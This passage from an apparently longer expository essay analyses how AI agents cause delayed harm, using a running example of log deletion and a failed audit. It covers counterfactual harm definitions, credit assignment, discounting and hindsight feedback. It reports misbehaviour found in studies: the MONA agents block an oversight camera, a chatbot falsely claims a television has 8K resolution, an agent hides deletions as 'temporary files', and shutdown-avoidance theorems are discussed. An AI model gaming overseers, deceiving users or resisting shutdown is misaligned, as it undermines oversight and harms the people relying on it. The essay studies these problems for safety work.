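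When harm is delayed, the method has a major advantage because the agent learns from the mentor's choices and never needs to observe a reward. If the mentor would keep the logs, the agent can find this out on day 0.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle, however. In the 2025 result, the bound on this number grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, leaving aside the other factors in the bound. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also requires perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, and old logs may look just like the temporary files that the agent has safely deleted a hundred times. Finally, the agent is judged only against its mentor, so if the mentor would also have deleted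 the logs, the deletion does not count as a mistake, even though the company fails the audit.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they entered one anyway. Calling for help works because the state is irreversible only for the robot, and a person can put the object back. An agent that realised its mistake on day 10 could also call an administrator, but from day 30 on nobody could restore the logs.

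## When a later harm counts as the plan's doing

The company fails its audit on day 90 because the agent deleted the logs on day 0, but other events in between may have mattered as much as the deletion. To decide whether the plan caused the failed audit, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### Comparing the deletion with an alternative

On the simplest definition, a plan harms someone if they end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) takes "otherwise" to mean in the closest possible world where the event does not occur.

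The verdict depends heavily on what that world contains. Suppose, as before, that freeing the disk earns 1 point and failing the audit loses 20. Suppose also that a full disk would have crashed the server, losing 30 points.

| What the agent might have done instead | Company's score | Effect of the deletion (score −19) by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Move the logs to a cheap archive | +1 | A harm of 20 |
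| Nothing, so the server crashes | −30 | A benefit of 11 |

Judging harm against the "closest" alternative can give odd results. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. If spraying both eyes is the alternative, the Joker helped Batman. Similarly, an agent that deleted only a company's logs could count as having helped the company if it would otherwise have deleted the customer database.

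Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, avoid this by making the evaluator name a default action for comparison. (Side-effect penalties need a similar choice of baseline.) They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable from its causes and from background facts outside the model. Leaving out the context, the harm done by action a with outcome y is

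h(a, y) = Σ P(y₀ | a, y) × max{0, U(a₀, y₀) − U(a, y)},

where a₀ is the default action, the sum runs over the outcomes y₀ it might have led to, and U measures how well off the person is. The evaluator uses what actually happened to infer the background facts, such as that an auditor was going to call. They then rerun the model with the default action and average how much better off the company would have been. Cases in which it would have been worse off count as zero, so they cannot cancel the harm in other cases.

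Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody. The second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

This difference cannot be determined from survival rates alone. Richens and colleagues cite a bound under which the rates in this example are compatible with any harm rate up to 20% for either treatment. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if developers retrain the agent. They propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the objective. In a model of antipsychotic drug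 doses, a slightly lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

### When the logs would have been lost anyway

Suppose the company, like PocketOS, keeps its backups on the same disk as its live data, and the disk fails on day 60. If the agent had left the logs alone, the disk failure would have destroyed them and the company would still have failed the audit. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause brings about the harm before another can.

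By the simple definition, the deletion did not harm the company, because the audit would have failed without it. The disk failure did not harm the company either, because the logs were already gone. Yet the company lost its records. The definition is acceptable if the company only wants to know whether forbidding the deletion would have saved the audit. But it is clearly wrong as an account of what happened to the logs, and under it an agent would escape blame for any mistake followed by an unrelated accident that would have done the same damage.

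Beckers and colleagues solve this with a finer definition of causation, which Halpern had developed earlier. An action x, rather than an alternative x′, causes an outcome o, rather than o′, if

- x and o both happened;
- the outcome would have been o′ if x′ had replaced x, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values;
- x contains no unnecessary parts.

In the example, one variable records whether the disk failure destroyed the logs. Its value is "no" because the logs had already been deleted. If the evaluator holds this variable at "no" and removes the deletion, the logs survive until the audit, so the deletion caused the loss.

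On their account, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than the alternative and falls below a default utility, which is roughly what the person could expect. If Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no claim to the clubs, so Batman has not harmed him. Likewise, an agent that does not make an extra backup nobody asked for has not harmed the company. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by the same three authors, measures harm as the gap between the actual utility and either the default or the alternative utility, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest gap counts.

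Beckers and colleagues also distinguish harm from strict harm, which requires that the alternative, left to run its course, would have been no worse. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car and injures its passenger, Bob. Compared with doing nothing, this is harm but not strict harm, because hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both crashes. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Likewise, deleting the logs was not a strict harm if the only alternative was to let the server crash, but it was if the agent could have used an archive.

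### Two agents, a later choice and many small steps

Now suppose that two agents each delete one of the last two copies of the logs, one on day 0 and the other on day 50. The company would have passed the audit with either copy, so by the simple definition each agent harmed it by 20 points. This is acceptable as long as nobody adds the two figures, because the company lost only 20 points in total. The definition also correctly counts the deletion on day 0, which is easy to overlook because the deletion on day 50 removed the last copy.

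If the auditor requires two matching copies, the simple definition gives the opposite result for the same deletions. If one agent had held back, the other's deletion would still have caused the audit to fail, so neither counts as having done any harm, which is hard to accept. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, the two deletions together caused the failure and each is part of the cause. Some philosophers similarly hold that several events can jointly harm someone even if none of them does so alone.

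A later human decision can also contribute to the harm. Suppose the company keeps its backups indefinitely, but on day 20 an administrator cancels the backup service to save money. Both acts count as harmful, because the live logs would have survived if the agent had not deleted them, and the backup would have survived if the administrator had not cancelled the service. This seems right about causes, although many people would feel that the administrator's free choice makes the agent less responsible. Richens and colleagues have a version of their definition that excludes selected causal paths, such as those through other people's decisions. That version gives the same result here, because even with the cancellation held fixed, the company would still have had the live logs without the agent's deletion.

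The comparison has to include what people would actually have done later, not the best they could have done. Beckers and colleagues discuss Barney, who takes one pill on Monday but, because he is misinformed, skips a second on Tuesday. Both pills together would have cured him, the Monday pill alone partly cures him, and without it nothing could have helped. The Monday pill did not harm him, even though he ends up less healthy than he could have been. Likewise, an agent that saves logs from a failing disk by moving them to a backup does no harm, even if an administrator later cancels that backup.

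Finally, suppose the agent deletes 1,000 log files one at a time, and the auditor can work around up to 100 missing files. By the simple definition, no single deletion did any harm, because 999 files would still be missing without it. An evaluator who approves deletions one by one would therefore see each as harmless, and the company would still fail. The definition gives a harm of 20 if the evaluator instead compares the whole plan with deleting nothing. On Beckers and colleagues' account, any 900 of the deletions together are a cause, because undoing them would leave only 100 files missing.

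Each small step may also carry a slight risk that people round down to zero. *Quantifying Harm* gives an invented example in which driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal accident on each trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. People tend to ignore risks this small, and Beckers and colleagues allow for that with a function that can set tiny probabilities to zero. Over ten million trips, however, the difference is about five deaths, which someone who judges each trip separately will not count.

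### Where the two formal accounts disagree

In the preemption case, Richens and colleagues can also conclude that the deletion was harmful, because they leave out the path by which it kept the disk failure from destroying the logs. Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of paths gives the evaluator too much freedom to get the verdict they want.

Richens and colleagues reply that no single formula could work for every case. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead because that is the only way she can stop Eve from torturing him to death. The two examples have the same causal model, but most people would say the theft harmed Bob, and fewer would say the shooting did. If that is right, the difference must come from what the evaluator is asking, such as whether the act is harmful in itself or overall. *The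 Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a philosophy paper, similarly argues that the simple definition fails because it judges every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation.

Holding variables fixed can also make a definition count harm where there seems to be none. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so he would have died either way. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer still harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have succeeded with the other sniper's inaction held fixed.

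The accounts also use different defaults. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who correctly prescribes a standard drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives zero harm, because the doctor followed them. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that here one should compare the drug with no treatment. They also point out that a default utility can hide harm that somebody later makes up for. If a thief takes Bob's money and a colleague replaces it, Bob is back at his default, so the theft no longer counts as harm. The deleted logs raise the same problem if an insurer covers the cost of the failed audit.

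These differences change the harm rates for the two treatments above. Richens and colleagues get 0% for the milder treatment and 10% for the riskier one, while Beckers and colleagues get 16% and 20%. The 16% are patients who died after the milder treatment but would have survived with the riskier one. Richens and colleagues would call that a smaller benefit, not a harm. But Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treated no one would count as causing no harm.

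An evaluator of agents probably does not need to settle this dispute, but should state the alternative, the default and anything held fixed before calculating the harm. The dispute is not over. In a paper LSE announced under the title *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Wingårdh argues that counterfactual accounts of harm get even most standard cases wrong.

### Causing harm and being to blame for it

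The doctor in the example harmed the patient, but few people would blame the doctor, because nobody could have foreseen the reaction. Beckers and colleagues note that even natural events can cause harm, whereas blame has a moral side. They leave a theory that combines harm and blame to later work.

Suppose one agent has read the company's rule to keep all logs for a year, and another has no access to the rule. If both delete the logs, they cause the same harm. It makes sense to fault the design of the agent that ignored the rule. When the agent had no access, the fault lies more with whoever assigned the task without mentioning the rule. An agent that could have opened the rule but never looked falls in between, and how much its design is at fault depends on how easy it would have been to check.

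Foreseeability depends on the information available at the time of the decision. Assuming the earlier 40% chance of an audit and that nobody restores the logs, the expected harm on day 0 was 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. If archiving the logs would have meant losing 1 point, deleting them was a bad decision, even if no auditor ever came. If we judged only by the outcome, we would blame the agent whose company was audited but not the one whose company wasn't, although both made the same decision with the same information.

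The same reasoning applies to the administrator who cancelled the backup. If the agent reported only that the cleanup was complete, the administrator had no reason to think that the backup held the last copy. If the agent listed the deleted files, the administrator could have known this and would bear more of the blame.

The law can also assign responsibility to someone who made no decision at the time of the harm. Beckers and colleagues report that the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended holding manufacturers, not drivers, responsible when self-driving cars crash.

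### The same problem for a learning agent

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a late reward or penalty. Researchers call this problem temporal credit assignment. Without a solution, a penalty on day 90 may discourage whatever the agent did on day 89 instead of the deletion that caused it.

Measuring harm one step at a time still misses the delayed harm. Richens and colleagues sketch a version of their method for sequences of decisions, in which each step's harm is the reward the default action would have earned at that step minus the actual reward. On day 0, deleting the logs and archiving them both earn 1 point, so the harm is zero. On day 90, no default action can produce the logs, so the harm is zero again. The ordinary reward still includes the loss of 20 points, but the extra penalty for harm never applies. To count the harm, the comparison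 on day 0 would have to include all the later effects of each action.

The number of candidate causes grows quickly with the delay. After n actions, there are n single actions that might have caused the harm, n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of any size. An agent that takes 50 actions a day has 50 single candidates and 1,225 pairs after one day, and 4,500 single candidates and about 10 million pairs after ninety days. Pairs matter because some harms, like the loss of both copies, need two actions. The agent has only one number to explain, the result of the failed audit, and it cannot try again except in a simulation that can restart the business from an earlier morning.

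*RUDDER* (2018), a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, tries to move late rewards back to the actions that earned them. It trains a neural network on complete runs to predict the final total reward from each beginning of a run. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) sets out the equations. The new reward at each step is, up to a scaling factor, the change in the prediction,

rₜ = Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁,

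where Gₜ is the total predicted after step t. The changes add up to the final prediction, so if that is accurate, the run's total reward stays the same and only its timing changes.

Suppose the network predicts a total of 0 before the agent acts. Once the agent deletes the logs, a good prediction is 1 − 0.4 × 20 = −7, again assuming that nobody will restore them.

| Event | Predicted total | New reward |
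|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the logs on day 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Either the auditor asks for them on day 90 | −19 | −12 |
| Or nobody asks | +1 | +8 |

The agent's record now shows a penalty of 7 at the deletion, whether or not the auditor comes. The reward left for day 90 averages zero, since 0.4 × (−12) + 0.6 × 8 = 0. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says the idea behind the method is that the expected future reward should be zero after redistribution.

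Arjona-Medina and colleagues demonstrate the method in two Atari games. Bowling gives a reward only at the end of a turn, which can last more than 200 frames. The method moved part of that reward back to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, the player scores only on picking up a treasure, and the method gave some of the reward for entering the room with the treasure and more as the player approached it. Both results show that the method can find useful earlier actions when turns are short and the agent can play thousands of times, but a company with one audit a year has far fewer complete runs to learn from.

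The prediction can also change because of an event that did not cause the harm. A letter from the auditor on day 80 would lower the predicted total sharply, although the letter did nothing to the logs. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) also points out that RUDDER can give credit only to actions the agent has tried. If an agent has always deleted old logs, the network predicts −7 before the deletion happens. The prediction does not change when the agent deletes the logs, so the deletion gets a reward of zero. To learn that deleting the logs is worse than archiving them, the agent would have to archive them at least sometimes.

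## How discounting, time limits and selection hide delayed harm

Suppose the agent knows for certain that an auditor will ask for the logs on day 90 and that the company will fail the audit without them. The agent then already knows that deleting the logs would cause the failure. It may still delete them, because its objective can give the failed audit almost no weight.

### Discounting

The simple total used so far gives late rewards the same weight as early ones. Most reinforcement learning uses the discounted return instead,

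G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and if it is close to 1, later rewards count strongly. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone with a low battery. The drone earns more right now by hovering above its users, but it may then lose power and fail its mission, so flying off to recharge can bring a higher return.

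One reason to discount rewards is that their sum can otherwise grow to infinity in a task that never ends. But discounting also makes the weight on each reward shrink exponentially with delay. With γ = 0.99, a harm of 100 that arrives after 500 steps counts as 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66. An agent that gains 1 point immediately by causing this harm ends up with a higher discounted total, even if it predicts the harm perfectly.

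Let g be the immediate gain and h the harm, which arrives d steps later. The gain outweighs the harm when γᵈh < g. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

d > ln(h/g) / (−ln γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a harm of 100 outweighs an immediate gain of 1 only if it occurs within about 458 steps (4.605 / 0.01005). With γ = 0.999, this break-even delay is about 4,600 steps, and the same harm after 500 steps counts as about 61.

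Making the harm larger does little to offset the discounting. A harm ten times as large moves the break-even point only 229 steps later, and a harm of one million points counts for less than 1 point after 1,375 steps. An explicit penalty for harm has the same weakness if it is part of the discounted sum. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome at each step and then discounts the result, so the penalty shrinks if the harm registers only at a late step.

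The formula discounts by the step, so the result depends on how many steps the agent takes each day. If the agent on the server takes one step a day, the loss of 20 points on day 90 still counts as about 8, so the agent keeps the logs. If it takes 50 steps a day, the audit is 4,500 steps away and the break-even delay of 298 steps passes in about six days, so the agent deletes the logs. The discount factor would have to be above about 0.9993 for the loss to outweigh the 1 point for freeing the disk.

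Discounting also makes it worthwhile to postpone a harm without preventing it. With γ = 0.99, a harm of 100 counts as about 1.8 if it arrives after 400 steps and 0.66 if it arrives after 500. An agent could therefore improve its return by giving up 1 point of reward now to delay the harm from step 400 to step 500.

Delaying good outcomes has the opposite effect and lowers the return. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a length tax. An extra turn that leaves the state unchanged delays all later rewards, which lowers the return by 1 − γ times their discounted value. Language models trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks. Looking up the company's rule on keeping records is an extra turn of this kind. It carries a small immediate penalty, and its main benefit, a passed audit, is heavily discounted.

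Discounting limits the weight of even a harm that never stops, because a cost of 1 point per step adds up to only 1/(1 − γ). *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes an agent miss its goal. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5, and each step costs the number of its current position plus 1. Without discounting, walking to the goal costs 15, while staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the best policy is never to leave. Georgiev and colleagues accept that discounting might suit very unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but consider it dangerous in robotics.

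### Time limits

A time limit is more abrupt than discounting, since everything after the last step has a weight of zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a problem called "Last Moment". An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap, earning 1 point for the jump and then losing 1 point at every later step. If the episode has a fixed length, the best policy is to wait and jump just before time runs out. The paper reports similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. Towards the end of its 300 steps, the robot threw itself forward to gain extra distance, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

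This behaviour is correct if the task really ends at the limit. Often the task continues, and developers use the limit only to restart training from varied situations. Many learning methods keep an estimate v(s) of the future return from each state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state towards r + γv(s′). At a true end no more reward follows, so the target is just r. A common mistake is to use r as the target at a time limit as well, which teaches the agent that no more reward follows there either.

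Partial-episode bootstrapping, Pardo and colleagues' correction, keeps the term γv(s′) in the target whenever an episode stops only because time ran out. If an episode times out just after the agent deletes the logs, then without discounting the uncorrected target is +1 and the corrected target is 1 − 20 = −19, provided the agent has learned that a server without its logs will fail its audit.

They tested this on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, in episodes of three steps. The agent trained with the correction learned to head for the more valuable goal, while the one trained without it always headed for the nearest, even when it could not get there in time. A one-legged robot trained with the correction in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

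For tasks that really do have a time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time is left. This improved results on many standard control tasks, but it also makes the last-moment jump possible. Without a clock, the agent's best strategy in that problem is to stay out of the trap. So a developer who adds a clock but wrongly treats the time limit as the end of the task could make delayed harm more likely.

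The correction also depends on a reliable estimate of what happens after the episode stops. If every training episode starts with intact logs and ends within a month, the agent never encounters an audit, and the correction may add nothing. Pardo and colleagues advise randomising the starting states, which here would mean starting some episodes on day 80 with the logs already gone. The correction also requires somebody to notice that the episode stopped early. When the agent passes its completion test, the program may record a true end even though the server keeps running.

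### Selection

Plans that cause delayed harm can also become common because people keep whatever scores best early on. Suppose 10% of plans skip a safeguard, such as archiving logs before deleting them, and score one standard deviation higher on average because skipping it saves time. Suppose also that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that a company keeps the top 1% of all plans.

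The cut-off for the top 1% is about 2.59 standard deviations above the careful plans' average, and a careful plan has about a 0.49% chance of exceeding it. A plan that skips the safeguard has about a 5.6% chance, because the cut-off is only 1.59 standard deviations above its own group's average. Out of 100,000 plans, roughly 440 of the 90,000 careful ones and 560 of the 10,000 others make the cut. Plans without the safeguard therefore make up 10% of all plans but about 56% of those the company keeps.

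| Plans kept | Share without the safeguard, if skipping it adds 1 standard deviation | Share if it adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 33% | 13% |
| Top 1% | 56% | 16% |
| Top 0.1% | 74% | 18% |

This can happen without any intent to deceive. The plans may come from a random generator, and the agents that carry them out may know nothing about audits. The company may even know what the safeguard is for, as long as it ranks plans by a score that leaves out the later harm. But the numbers here are invented, and the effect is much weaker when skipping the safeguard brings only a small advantage. If careful plans also tended to score well early, selection would favour them instead.

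Evaluators can reject plans without the safeguard before ranking the rest, or deduct enough points to cancel the advantage of omitting it. A deduction of one standard deviation would bring these plans' share back to 10%. Both fixes require evaluators to know which safeguards matter.

### Higher discount factors and average reward

Raising the discount factor (γ) is the simplest remedy for discounting, but it makes learning noisier because the return then includes more random events. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of about 7 at γ = 0.99 and 22 at γ = 0.999. Estimating the average return with the same precision therefore takes about ten times as many runs at the higher γ. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, agents that did not know how much time was left often failed badly when trained without discounting.

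It is also hard to know how high the discount factor needs to be. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between 1 point now and 2 points five steps later. The agent takes the single point if its discount factor is low and waits if it is high. Every finite problem has a critical value above which the discounted choice is also the best in the long run. That value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, and the agent usually doesn't know in advance how long a delayed harm will take to appear.

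Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward per step instead, with no discount factor. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also describes this as more principled for tasks without a natural end. Averaging works well for harm that recurs. If the agent deletes the logs every 90 days and each deletion eventually leads to a failed audit, its average reward is −19/90, or about −0.21 a day, however long each audit takes to arrive.

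A single harm, however, disappears from the average. If the agent deletes the logs once and the server then runs for ever, the loss of 19 points averages out to zero. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) write in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that policies that are optimal for average reward "ignore transient reward". The failed audit would count only if it had a lasting effect, such as the permanent loss of the company's licence. Average reward therefore suits an agent that repeats the same job, but is a poor choice for preventing rare disasters. Georgiev and colleagues add that it can favour a loop with small penalties that never reaches the goal, unless the bonus for reaching the goal is in the right range.

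### Constraints without discounting

Developers can also discount the task reward but put a separate limit on the undiscounted probability of harm. With the earlier 40% chance of an audit, a limit of 5% would rule out deleting the logs without restoring them, whether the audit came after 90 days or 900. This approach seems to suit rare, serious harms best, because no gain elsewhere can compensate for breaking the limit.

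The limit still needs an end date. If a server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious data loss each day whatever anyone does, the chance is about 31% over ten years and approaches certainty over an unlimited period. No policy could then satisfy a 5% limit. The evaluator has to choose a window that covers the likely delays without making the limit impossible to meet.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when every action has a fixed result, a discounted value can still show whether a system will safely reach its target. If the system will arrive safely after N steps, the value is βᴺ for a discount factor β, which is small but above zero. If it never will, the value is exactly zero. This check works with exact values, but the error in a learned estimate could easily hide the difference between zero and 0.0066, the value when the target is 500 steps away and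 β is 0.99. When results depend on chance, a positive value shows only that safe arrival is possible.

As Hiremath warned, the penalties that many programs use to enforce limits fade while no harm appears. A penalty that decays toward zero by 5% a day would lose 99% of its size in the 90 days before the next audit.

### The cost of planning further ahead

All these remedies give the agent more reason to plan for the distant future, including in ways the company would not like. An agent that loses 20 points for a failed audit on day 90 has a reason to keep the logs, but also a reason to forge them or to keep the auditor away.

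*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a small simulation. An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. Agents trained to look only one step ahead, with guidance on which steps were useful, pushed in one box as intended. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both.

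In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that under certain conditions, more patient agents will give up more to control whether anyone presses their shutdown button. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. A low discount factor is not a complete defence, since Turner notes in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that short-sighted policies might still seek short-term power.

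In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes how much such theorems reveal about catastrophic risk. He argues that an agent that respects human preferences would take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing could be disastrous. He also examines a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that applies when the discount factor is high enough. Their argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible for current systems because they carry over what they learn to new situations. His objections weaken the step from these theorems to real agents, but the camera experiment does not depend on that step and still shows that, at least in a toy setting, a longer horizon can lead to worse behaviour when the reward is flawed.

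Farquhar and colleagues' own method instead sets the discount factor to zero. The agent maximises only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This removes the incentive to set up a trick over several steps, but the agent may miss good plans that the overseer does not understand. The overseer's judgement also must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based it on simulated outcomes in a loan-approval task, the agent learned to exploit those outcomes. With this method, the failed audit on day 90 counts against the deletion only if the overseer foresees it on day 0.

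## Feedback given before the consequences are known

Human raters usually judge an agent's work before anyone knows how it turned out. Many developers train language models on such judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the value of a response depends on later events, raters have to guess that value, and the response can influence their guess.

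*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. In one transcript, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it had 8K, although the listing didn't give its resolution. The customer bought it. A customer who rates the conversation at this point has good reason to be pleased.

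Raters can also misjudge what they are seeing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to pick up a ball but only hovered in front of it, and the person watching still believed it had succeeded. A second camera angle would have shown the failure, whereas the satisfied customer saw the whole conversation and misjudged its consequences.

Liang and colleagues define two values for the same conversation. The foresight value is the customer's expected benefit based on their beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected benefit according to a separate world model. When the chatbot makes the customer more optimistic, only the foresight value changes.

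The same can happen with the logs. Suppose an administrator rates the agent's report on day 0. Given an honest report, the administrator would estimate a 40% chance of a failed audit, making the deletion worth −7 points, as in the earlier calculation. If the agent calls the logs "temporary files", the estimate might drop to 2%, raising the deletion's apparent value to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. If archiving the logs loses the 1 point earned by freeing the disk, it is worth 0. Training on these ratings therefore favours deletion with the misleading report over archiving, although the deletion's true value is still −7. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the agent sometimes produces such reports and training reinforces whatever gets the higher rating.

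### Rating a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to simulate what happens next and ask for the rating afterwards. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer decides which of three items to buy, or buys nothing.
3. A world model generates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution.
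4. An evaluator who knows the conversation and the outcome compares the service with that of a second store and picks the better one.

Developers then train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

With partial hindsight, the customer learns only some of the facts, typically whether the purchased item meets the requirement, while with oracle hindsight the customer learns all of them. The difference matters in one of the paper's failure cases, where a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. With oracle hindsight, the customer would have known that the other model also met the requirement and was $180 cheaper.

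Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings improve as the simulation runs further into the future. They assume that the reward at each step stays between two fixed bounds, r_min and r_max, that the discount factor γ is below 1, and that raters choose the better of two runs more reliably the larger the difference between them. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two policies is off by at most

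γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

This bound shrinks exponentially with N, but it can start very large. With one step a day, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −20 and +1, it is about 840 points after 90 days and takes about 760 days to fall below 1 point. The bound allows for the worst case, a loss of 20 points on every later day. A simulation only has to reach day 90 to reveal a single failed audit on that day, but nobody knows on day 0 that 90 days is enough.

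The theorem is only about where the simulation stops. It assumes that everything before that point happens with the right probabilities, so it gives no protection against a simulator that leaves out auditors.

### Experiments with simulated and real customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on products, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 test cases. The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the item failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

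The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Feedback during training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left customers almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, customers' utility rose from negative to 0.18, still far below the maximum of 1.

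In a study of 200 people, each participant shopped for an item that met an assigned requirement, using one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each of the ten scenarios had ten people per version. Participants asked questions, received pre-written answers from their version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item.

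| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have slightly preferred the worse chatbot. For that chatbot, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility. This is good evidence that early ratings can be misleading, although the participants had no money at stake in the purchase. They also learned the outcome within a five-minute session, so the study can't show how people rate an agent when the consequences take months.

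### The simulator's blind spots

One objection is that the simulator may make the same mistakes as the model it helps to train, especially if they are the same model. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator can work without access to the conversation. Its errors then do not depend on what the chatbot says, so training does not reward the chatbot for distorting the simulator's predictions. The last row of the first table supports this, since using a weaker simulator reduced utility only slightly.

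The reply works well for a chatbot that only gives advice, because what it says can't change a television's resolution. It is weaker for an agent that acts, because the simulator needs the action as an input to predict its effects. If the simulator's predictions reflect a false assumption that the company keeps backups for a year, it will always predict that somebody could restore the logs. That consistent error is enough to make training favour deletion, even though the agent has no influence over the simulator.

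The shop was also an easy test, because a television's resolution is fixed and the seller already has it on file. Simulating the outcome is little more than checking a list, and no such list exists for future audits.

Liang and colleagues checked whether their simulated customers behaved like people by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is not many, because a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. Also, the test measured whether the model judges a service as people do, which is a different skill from predicting what will happen to a server.

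*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a stricter check. A description of a user can look reasonable and still omit details needed to reproduce their behaviour, so the method simulates the user with several models and compares each simulated conversation with a real one. Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but an omission they all share can be found only by comparison with the real conversation. For the server, the equivalent check would compare simulated years with the company's actual audit history.

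### Approval without outcomes

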